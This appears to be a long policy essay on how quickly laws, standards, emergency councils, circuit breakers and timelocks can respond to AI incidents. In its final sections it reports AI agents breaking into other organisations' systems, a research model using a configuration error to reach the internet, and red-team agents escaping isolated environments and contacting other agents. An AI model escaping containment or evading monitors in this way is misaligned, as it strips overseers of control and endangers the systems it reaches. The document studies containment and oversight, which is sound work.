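Both states require developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These deadlines are short by the standards of lawmaking, but the reports would have come too late to help contain the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until July 20, 2026, a week after Hugging Face had cut them off, so its report would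 have been due on July 23.

The intrusion might not have counted as a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed every part of the fourth definition. Legislators had good reason to avoid many trivial reports, but the threshold may exclude the near misses that a regulator could learn most from.

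From January 2028, New York's regulator must publish a report on incidents, with any changes to the law it recommends. The Illinois report is due a year later, about 30 months after the governor signed the Act. Legislators can act sooner, but the official reviews of whether these laws work will come long after the laws were drafted.

### Congress

Congress has mostly argued about whether states may regulate AI at all. Technology companies want a federal law that overrides, or preempts, state laws because one national rule would be simpler to comply with than dozens of state rules. Many state legislators oppose preemption because Congress might block their laws without passing a strong one itself.

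Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts the fight over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

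Two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed in a discussion draft to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

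On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees that day. In November, Trahan announced she would rewrite the preemption clause so that stricter state laws survived. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

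The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass bills in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if all Democrats voted together, most bills would need support from some Republican senators, and then either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

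Democrats aren't entirely united either. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take over some of their work. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to investigate AI failures as they happen and tell Congress what caused them, which could shorten the time lawmakers need to understand an incident.

### Two laws passed within two weeks

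Legislatures can work much faster than this. During the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury sent Congress a proposal on September 20 for a $700 billion bank rescue. The House rejected a revised version on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and share prices fell sharply the same day. The Senate passed another version on October 1, and the House passed it two days later by 263 to 171. President Bush signed it that afternoon, 13 days after the Treasury sent its proposal.

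The UK's Coronavirus Act became law on March 25, 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Infections could have grown about fourfold in those six days, given the three-day doubling time that Pellis and colleagues estimated for the early epidemic.

These laws had advantages that AI bills lack. The harm was visible and getting worse every day, so legislators who wanted to wait had to justify the delay. The House still rejected the bank rescue in its first vote, but the fall in share prices helped change enough minds within four days. Nothing comparable has happened with AI. The Hugging Face intrusion was over before most people heard of it, and few voters lost anything.

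Both laws also relied mainly on existing institutions. Congress gave money to the Treasury, which already had staff and contacts at the banks. Parliament gave extra powers to ministers, health services and the police. The FRONTIER Act would instead impose duties on private companies, so its drafters have to define which models and incidents it covers, and someone has to find qualified auditors.

British officials had also begun drafting a bill for an influenza outbreak after a pandemic exercise in 2016, which gave them a starting point in 2020. Parliament could accept broad powers more easily because most of the Act would expire after two years and members could vote on its temporary powers every six months.

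Passing laws quickly caused problems. Prosecutors who reviewed early charges under the Coronavirus Act found that the police had misused it in every case. Congress avoided a different mistake by writing the bank rescue law broadly. The Treasury had planned to buy bad mortgage investments, but within two weeks it decided to buy shares in the banks instead, and it didn't need a new law to do so. A law that specified the original method in detail would have been out of date almost at once.

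These are famous exceptions, and urgent laws that failed in committee attract less attention. Still, they show that the minimum time needed to pass a law is closer to a week than to three years.

### Technical standards

Laws often leave technical detail to standards, which describe how to do things like test a system or keep records. The main international standards bodies are ISO and the IEC, whose members are national standards organisations. A working group of experts writes a draft, the national organisations comment on it, and the group revises it. The draft then usually goes through two formal ballots, one lasting about 12 weeks and the other about eight.

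The ballots therefore take roughly five months. According to Meserole, the AI risk management standard took four to five years, so voting can explain only about a tenth of that time. Most of the rest presumably went to drafting, commenting and reaching agreement.

Expert committees are slowed by their meeting schedules. Members usually have other jobs, and a disagreement that arises just after one meeting may wait months for the next. Reaching consensus also takes time. ISO expects a group to resolve any sustained opposition from an important interest, though it does not require unanimity.

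Satisfying everyone is harder than winning a vote. Suppose 20 national organisations each have a 95% chance of accepting a draft, independently of one another. The chance that all 20 accept it is only 36%, but at least three-quarters of them almost certainly will. A group that tries to satisfy everyone will therefore have to revise most drafts, while one that needed only a large majority could publish nearly all of them. The extra revisions do produce standards that more companies are willing to use.

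Slow work on standards delayed the AI Act itself. A company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, which is much easier than working out from the Act what a regulator will accept. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards for high-risk systems by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the duties for those systems.

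The Commission had tried to save time by asking for the standards more than a year before the Act became law. But politicians were still changing the text in 2023 while the experts wrote technical rules for it, which limited how much the early start could help.

Another limit is that few people understand frontier models well enough to write a test, and many of them work for the companies that the test would cover. Illinois will face the same problem with its audits, because auditors must have worked with experts in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The 18 months before the first audits give the auditing profession some time to grow.

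### Research ethics boards

Ethics boards decide whether researchers may carry out studies on people. They have to judge risks before anyone knows the results, much as a committee would if it reviewed an AI system before release.

Under US federal rules, a full review requires a meeting attended by a majority of the board, including at least one member whose main concerns are outside science. Much of the delay can come from waiting for that meeting. If a board meets every four weeks and wants applications two weeks in advance, an application that arrives on a random day waits four weeks on average, two until the next cut-off and two more until the meeting. If the board asks for changes and wants to discuss them, the researchers wait at least another four weeks.

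That comes to eight weeks, even if the members spend only an hour on the application. Meeting every two weeks with one week's notice would halve the delay without requiring members to read faster. But they would have to be available twice as often, which is difficult for busy doctors or professors.

US rules let a review board's chair or one experienced member approve certain kinds of minimal-risk study without waiting for a meeting. Similarly, a company might reserve human approval for an AI agent's riskiest actions.

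High-risk research can also move quickly if everyone gives it priority. In March 2020, British researchers designed the RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for people in hospital with Covid-19. They enrolled their first patient nine days after drafting the plan, so the ethics review must have taken less than nine days. British rules at the time allowed a committee up to 60 days to give its opinion on a drug trial.

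RECOVERY was exceptional. It tested mostly familiar drugs, reviewers put it ahead of other work, and the danger of waiting was obvious. If every application had received the same priority, none would have moved up the queue. A committee on AI could keep some time free for urgent cases, but would need to decide beforehand what counts as urgent.

### Why the law lags

Procedure is one explanation for the delay, since two chambers have to agree, committees have to meet, and the public needs time to comment. It explains much of the delay in standards and the later stages of the AI Act, but less of the delay in voting. The EU amended the Act in eight months, and the Illinois legislature finished with its bill eight days after senators passed it.

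Political disagreement better explains why Congress has been slow to act. Members have written detailed bills, and the bank rescue shows that they can pass one within two weeks. But they disagree about what states may do and how much to require of companies. Disagreement can stop a state bill too. A Utah bill written by Fiefia passed a House committee without opposition, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

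People disagree about the cause of this deadlock. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argues that conflicting state rules would be especially expensive for small businesses. Industry has influence but doesn't always win. The Senate removed the ban on state laws almost unanimously, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after Schruers's group asked him to veto it.

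Some delay of this kind is useful when legislators don't yet know what to require, as in the Collingridge dilemma. But the dispute over preemption is mainly about who should make the rules, and waiting for more evidence about AI won't settle it.

A third view is that the lag matters less than it seems because existing law already applies to AI. A company that uses an AI agent to defraud its customers, for example, has still committed fraud. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, four US federal authorities, including the Federal Trade Commission, announced that they would apply existing laws on discrimination and unfair business practices to automated systems. England's first Covid-19 lockdown rules similarly relied on a 1984 public health law rather than the new Coronavirus Act.

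This view is strongest for familiar harms and for containment, since courts can already freeze stolen money. The new state laws also leave older law in place. The duties in Illinois's law add to those under other laws, and its definition of catastrophic risk uses the existing crimes of murder, assault, extortion and theft.

That definition, which covers conduct by a model that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", also shows where older law may fall short. Criminal law usually depends on what somebody intended or knew, and a developer may not have intended its agent to break into a computer. A victim could sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove what precautions it failed to take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that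 would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the companies responsible. Their sponsors evidently think existing law leaves the outcome too uncertain.

Existing law also applies mostly after harm has occurred. It rarely requires developers to publish their safety plans, admit auditors or report near misses, and regulators can't respond to incidents they don't hear about. Imposing those duties would take new statutes.

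Even a regulator that already has the power to act may not use it promptly. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted AI chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, a scandal about the company broke on October 29, 2026. The US Commerce Department took only 18 days to issue a rule against a related loophole, which let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and 25 days to put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. Neither step required a new statute. But the department's agents had already investigated Megaspeed for months before the department passed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025, almost a year before the scandal.

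## Standing powers and automatic triggers

The US Commerce Department already had the power to act against Megaspeed, but somebody still had to decide to use it. A community can also decide in advance what evidence will count, who will act on it and what they will do, which puts the decision before detection in the response loop. The debate may take years, but it won't delay the response if it ends before the emergency begins.

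Some of these arrangements rely on a standing power, which is authority granted in advance to a small body to act in an emergency without a new decision by the wider group. Arbitrum's Security Council has one. Other arrangements rely on a trigger, which is a measurable condition that sets off a specified response, such as the temperature at which a sprinkler opens.

| Form | What it responds to | Who decides at the time | Action | How it can fail |
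|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small body with emergency powers | Reports of an emergency | The members, by vote | A freeze, halt or shutdown | Outsiders deceive or influence the members, or the power outlasts the emergency |
| If-then commitment | Results of capability tests | Usually the company that made the commitment | Stronger safeguards or a pause | The test measures the wrong thing, or the company rewrites the commitment |
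| Machine-enforced limit | Each action an agent attempts | Software, within limits that people set | Block, change or hold the action | False alarms and missed attacks |
| Agile regulation | New evidence about a technology | A regulator with delegated authority | A revised rule without a new statute | Reviews become a formality, or the public loses its say |

Stock exchanges provide the best evidence on automatic triggers. They have used them since 1988, and their records show what happened to the second.

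### Five seconds in May 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. Shortly after 2:30 p.m., they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

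According to the journalist Drum (2010), one investment firm was selling $4 billion of the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW, reports that investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those who wanted to increase them bought only about 50,000.

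At 2:45:28 CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, automatically stopped trading in it for five seconds. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. CME's control halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent at the time. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then rose.

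Prices rose even though nobody had dealt with the cause. FOW reports that the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, during the recovery. CME Group (2010) credits the recovery to the pause, which it says let buyers place orders. CME was assessing its own product, and a single event can't show what would have happened without a pause. But the explanation is plausible, since a shortage of buyers had caused the fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a joint advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, though its members warned that five seconds might be too short if major news broke.

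The pause applied only to futures. In the stock market, about 14% of securities fell much further than the rest, some to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on. CFTC and SEC staff found people divided over whether the slowdown brought in more buyers or sent sell orders to exchanges with even fewer.

The stock market also had a general circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall. But the SEC notes that the lowest threshold was then a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. The Dow was down just over 9% at its lowest that day, so the circuit breaker didn't trigger.

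### Today's circuit breakers

The exchanges have since lowered the thresholds, switched to the broader S&P 500 and added a rule for individual shares.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close | All US share trading halts for 15 minutes, if this happens before 3:25 p.m. |
| S&P 500 falls 13% | The same |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
| A share's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |

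The band moves with the share's average price over the previous five minutes, and is 5% either side for most large companies.

The 7% rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. On March 16, according to a New York Stock Exchange filing in the Federal Register (2021), the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, before most of the index's stocks had completed their opening auctions. The exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 securities in all four halts.

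CME still halted its futures by hand. Its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute after the trigger, even though the exchanges had opened the call before the index reached 7% and the decision was already made. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

The MWCB Working Group, which the exchanges formed to study the halts, concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended. Prices became less erratic after trading resumed. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how quickly the market would have calmed without a halt. The halts gave people time to think, but on three of the four days the index still closed lower than it was when trading stopped.

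A badly chosen trigger can make a panic worse. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the next threshold. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, once within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that week.

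### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had no automatic stop for its own errors. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers, leaving an old, defective function on the eighth. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, that server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

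Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. Once trading began, senior staff saw large holdings build up in one account, but the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the server kept trading, which increased the loss. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, which then began making the same mistake.

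The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight eventually built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, at an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million might have acted within about a second. That limit might have been too low for normal business, since the account also held other trades, but even a limit 100 times as high would have stopped the trading within a minute and a half. A simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would also have revealed the fault.

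The SEC had already required brokers to have such controls. Knight's compliance staff checked the firm's existing controls and decided they were sufficient, without asking what would happen if the order system failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a defective certificate. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, far less than the trading loss. A test that sent faulty orders through the system would have been much more useful than the certificate.

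### Small bodies with emergency powers

An automatic trigger works only for emergencies that somebody has described in advance. For other emergencies, a community can authorize a few people to act. Since 1932 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has been able to lend outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of its board agree. On September 16, 2008, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Congress took 13 days to pass a bank rescue that autumn.

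California may create a comparable power over AI. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an expert report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, whose proposals would let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model. Companies would have to prove beforehand that the shutdown works, rather than find out during an emergency, as Knight did.

The number of votes required affects both speed and safety. Suppose each of a council's 12 members has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour. If nine must agree, the council can assemble enough members within the hour 79% of the time. If seven are enough, this rises to 98%, but an attacker then has to deceive only seven people. Attackers deceived council members at Drift in April 2026.

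A high threshold doesn't protect against every kind of capture, though. If action takes nine votes out of 12, any four members can block it, so a company that wants to keep its model online needs influence over only four people. Members from different organisations, with no financial stake in the result, would be harder to win over. The council should also have to publish its reasons soon after acting. It should have to explain decisions not to act too, because a captured council could do most of its damage by doing nothing.

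Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. An expiry date does little if the person who holds the power can extend it. The UK's Coronavirus Act had a better arrangement, since ministers held most of the temporary powers but Parliament voted on whether to keep them.

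### Company commitments tied to capability tests

AI companies have written triggers for themselves, known as if-then commitments. If tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place before it continues training or releases the model. The company first describes a harm the model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, then chooses tests that should detect the ability before it becomes dangerous.

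The trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs two months to strengthen its safeguards. A model might cross the threshold just after a test, and the safeguards could then arrive five months later. If the ability doubles every four months, it will have grown 2.4-fold by then, so the threshold must be at least 2.4 times lower than the dangerous level. Monthly testing would reduce the factor to 1.7. With an 89-day doubling time and tests every three months, the factor would be 3.3.

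Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known example. The company promised to pause training or delay a release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Under the policy, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because testing could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

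In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument for the change is that if one company stops while its rivals continue, dangerous models still arrive, and the company that stopped has less influence over how people build and use them. But if every company adopted the same condition, only the leader would ever have to pause, and in a close race nobody would. The original pledge was also most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company. If a company can rewrite its trigger, its pledge is a statement of intent that may be sincere but isn't binding.

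Amin and colleagues propose yes-or-no gates that automatically block a release when a model fails a critical safety test, so that engineers under commercial pressure can't overrule the result. Good scores on other tests wouldn't make up for the failure. The gates would prevent quiet exceptions, but executives could still change them, and somebody would still have to decide what to do about an unclear result.

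The test may also understate what an agent can do. In a16z crypto's test, structured guidance made the same agent far more successful. A company that tested only the unaided agent might not activate its trigger, even though attackers who gave the agent better guidance could exceed the threshold. Letting outside testers use their own tools would reduce this risk, as would always treating "cannot rule out" as a yes.

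### Limits enforced by software

Software can apply a limit to an agent before each action takes effect. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose AGIL, a company system that would use machine learning to do this. It would search the company's network for AI systems, including ones that staff use without permission, and score each interaction for risk. A gateway between the AI and the company's data would then permit, modify or deny the action, or hold it for a person, with a target time of under a tenth of a second. The system would also keep a tamper-evident log of each decision and recommend rule changes, while people set the policies and thresholds.

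Nobody has tested this design, and Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi acknowledge that they haven't built a prototype. They compared it with three kinds of incident on paper and estimated, for example, that it would have stopped an agent at Meta in less than a second. That agent posted unrequested advice on an internal forum, which led to engineers gaining access they shouldn't have had. The estimate assumes that the software would have managed the hard part, recognising that a forum post was outside the agent's role.

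Their case for machine speed also relies on the fastest examples. The 27-second intrusion they cite was CrowdStrike's fastest case, and the average one leaves a prepared team time to act. They are right, though, that a process requiring several people to notice an attack, discuss it and approve a response will be too slow for the fastest ones.

False alarms could be the greatest practical difficulty. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each act every ten seconds, or about 8.6 million actions a day, and one action in a million is harmful. If the software stops 99% of harmful actions and one in 1,000 harmless ones, it would stop about nine harmful actions a day and more than 8,600 harmless ones. Reviewing each stopped action for one minute would take six people on duty around the clock. They would find a real problem only about once in 1,000 reviews, which would almost inevitably lead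 to approval fatigue.

Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi would introduce the system gradually. It would only observe for the first three months, record what it would have blocked for the next three, and then start blocking actions by high-risk systems. This is a sensible precaution because the company could count false alarms before they interrupted any work.

Simple limits avoid much of the problem because they don't require software to judge the agent's intentions. A wallet could refuse to send more than $1,000 a day without a second signature, and a server could stop an agent after a fixed number of messages. Knight lacked a control of this kind. Such limits can't detect a harmful action that stays within them, but they cap how much can go wrong before a person looks.

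### Delegated rules, sandboxes and review dates

A legislature can also make rules faster to change by passing a broad statute and letting a regulator fill in the details, as the EU did with part of the AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can change that threshold without a new law, and the Council and Parliament normally have three months to object. That is a long wait in a crisis, but much shorter than the 39 months it took to make the Act.

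A regulatory sandbox lets companies try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, before the regulator decides what to require of everyone. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016. Sandboxes help with the Collingridge dilemma because officials can learn about a technology while it is still easy to change. But companies volunteer for them, and those with the most dangerous products have the least reason to apply.

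In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend continuous monitoring and rules that adjust when measured effects pass set thresholds. They compare this to financial risk models and public health surveillance, but give no example of an AI rule that has adjusted this way. Banifatemi works for Cognizant, a technology company whose monitoring product the article recommends. The claim that sandboxes let policy evolve as fast as technology seems too strong, because a regulator that collects data every second may still need months to consult people about a change.

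A rule's review date has little force if nothing happens when officials miss it. Some statutes solve this by attaching a consequence to the deadline.

### Deadlines with consequences

Kornbluh, a former US ambassador, wants Congress to create an expert agency for AI and set firm deadlines for its work. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect automatically, so the regulator as well as the companies would be subject to a trigger.

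Congress did something similar for hazardous waste in 1984. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of deadlines for setting treatment standards. If the agency missed the last one, in May 1990, the law would have banned companies from putting the remaining listed wastes in landfills at all. The companies most likely to object to strict standards therefore had a strong interest in the agency finishing on time. A weak default would instead let companies gain from every delay.

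The rest of the proposal is meant to keep the agency from becoming weak or captured. Kornbluh argues that industry influence and slow procedure were already hampering regulators, and that the Supreme Court has made matters worse by letting the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. She therefore wants the statute to set out the main duties, give the agency a separate source of funding, and let citizens and state attorneys general enforce the rules in court. Companies would have to show that their models were safe, and independent testers would check the evidence.

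Experts would write the technical standards. She cites a framework by Senator Mark Kelly under which federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to biosafety levels for laboratories. This would turn the companies' if-then commitments into law, so no company could drop them because a rival had. The agencies would have six months to publish the standards, which seems optimistic given how long Europe's standards bodies have taken, so the quality of the default rules could matter a great deal.

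Lawmakers can also override their own triggers, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards were late. They may drop a default that seems unreasonable when it is due to take effect, so Congress would do better to choose one that companies could follow, such as a temporary limit on who may use a model.

### Regulators that use AI

Kornbluh reports that the US government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs. A small staff can't read every incident report or examine every model by hand, so regulators might want to use AI themselves, although Kornbluh doesn't argue for this. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga recommend national observatories that combine incident data with test results, and they expect AI agents to help assess risks continuously.

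AI could speed up detection and understanding the most, as it did when Hugging Face investigated its intrusion. A regulator could use AI to search reports from many companies for a shared weakness, or to compare a draft rule with existing law. These tools would improve as the models did. AI would do much less to settle political disagreement.

Regulators may also be slow to adopt it, because agencies that can't list their AI systems aren't ready to depend on them for urgent decisions. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office in which only 5 of 20 federal agencies gave comprehensive information about how they used AI.

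A regulator's model could also share the blind spots of the model it is examining. In their review of 130 studies, Amin and colleagues identify a related weakness in which automated evaluators become confident together without independent evidence. Renting the model from a company under investigation would add a conflict of interest. Regulators could reduce both risks by running an openly available model on their own computers, comparing its conclusions with those of a different model, and testing whether it finds problems they have planted. A named official should still sign any shutdown order, so that the people it affects know whom to challenge.

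### Keeping the public's consent

In *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM, the engineer Rahul Chandel argues that companies should build legal and ethical rules into the software that runs their systems. His team sent notifications in 47 markets, and legal reviews held up each new algorithm for weeks. A reader objected that building in such rules would give power to the people who write the code, ignore democratic process and amount to deregulation. Chandel replied that people would still write the rules, and that he had in mind routine work such as fraud checks, while anything serious would go to a person.

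His reply answers the worry about machines making law, but only part of the worry about consent. Turning a law into code means choosing what vague words like "reasonable" require in each case, and engineers would often make that choice without the public knowing. Publishing the coded rules and letting people appeal would help.

Deciding in advance creates a similar difficulty even without software. The public can best object while a trigger is still hypothetical, but few people besides the affected companies are paying attention then. Many learn about the power only when somebody uses it, as some of Arbitrum's users did. By then it is too late to object to that use, and a body that surprises people may lose the power. Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending in 2010 after public anger over the rescues.

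A community can limit this risk by reopening the question after each use. The exchanges ran their market-wide circuit breakers as a pilot that would expire unless the SEC extended it. After the halts of March 2020, a task force met ten times, and a second group spent six months on its study. As a result, the futures market raised its overnight limit from 5% to 7%. The SEC then invited public comments and made the rule permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

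## Slowing the AI systems instead

A trading halt gives people more time to think. Institutions can similarly delay the point at which harm from AI agents becomes irreversible, instead of speeding up their own response. The lock on the stolen DAO ether did this by accident. Designers can do it deliberately by delaying particular actions, and some AI researchers and executives want to slow the development of AI itself.

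### A 48-hour timelock

Suppose a lending service on a blockchain uses a timelock that delays every withdrawal above $100,000 by 48 hours, during which a small council can cancel it. An AI agent with a stolen key requests $20 million. The council takes 6 hours to notice the request, 6 to establish that the key was stolen, 16 to agree on what to do and 2 to cancel the withdrawal. It finishes 30 hours after the request, 18 hours before the money would have left. Without the timelock, the money could have gone within a minute.

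A 24-hour timelock would have delayed this theft without preventing it. Even 48 hours would be too short if nobody noticed a weekend request for 30 hours, because the whole response would then take 54 hours. An automatic alert for every large withdrawal would probably be a less burdensome protection than a longer wait.

Honest customers pay for the delay. If they make 200 large withdrawals a day, averaging $250,000, about $100 million is waiting at any time. At 5% interest, that costs them $5 million a year, or about $68 per withdrawal. The timelock would have to prevent a $20 million theft about once every four years to justify the cost. Some customers would lose much more. If the price of the asset fell 10% during the wait, someone trying to sell $250,000 of it would lose $25,000. The service could spare many customers the delay by exempting withdrawals to addresses they have used for months.

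Timelocks on changes to a contract's code also delay repairs. Developers who announce a repair reveal the flaw, and an attacker then has 48 hours to exploit it. Networks such as Arbitrum therefore let a council skip the wait in an emergency, which makes the council's members targets.

### Limits, reversible actions and staged release

A rate limit caps how much can happen in a given period, so a thief has to take money gradually instead of all at once. If no more than $1 million a day can leave the lending service, a thief can take at most $1.25 million during a 30-hour response and $33 million during a 33-day one. The limit has to cover the whole service, because an agent could get round a limit on each account by opening many accounts. Honest customers then share the daily allowance with the thief, and a rumour of theft could prompt them all to try to withdraw at once.

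Making an AI system's actions reversible is often less burdensome than slowing the system down. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, so an agent that deletes the wrong ones does no lasting damage if someone notices within that time. Payments are harder to reverse, because a shop that accepts a reversible payment must either wait before shipping the goods or risk losing both the goods and the money. Nothing can reverse the theft of a secret once the thief has read it.

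AI companies can also release a model in stages, beginning with a few users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes such a plan for GPT-6 Astra, which, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI planned to give the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people who defend computer systems. This gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model, but only until another developer releases one without restrictions.

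The version for everyone else refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still complied with about one in 12, and a determined attacker can keep trying. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

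### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
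| OpenAI, announced August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Software to block escape attempts, and manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until October 1 | Repairs, tighter network restrictions and better shutdown systems |

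OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the August measures: the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The company had already said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI redesigned its research systems so that an agent couldn't reach the internet by breaking through a single barrier. It also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools. The monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so it makes research more expensive even after training resumes.

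About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI paused training again, this time for its most capable models generally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on October 1.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents attack the barriers around its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents working on other tasks. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses and that none offered an easy way to escape undetected by its monitors.

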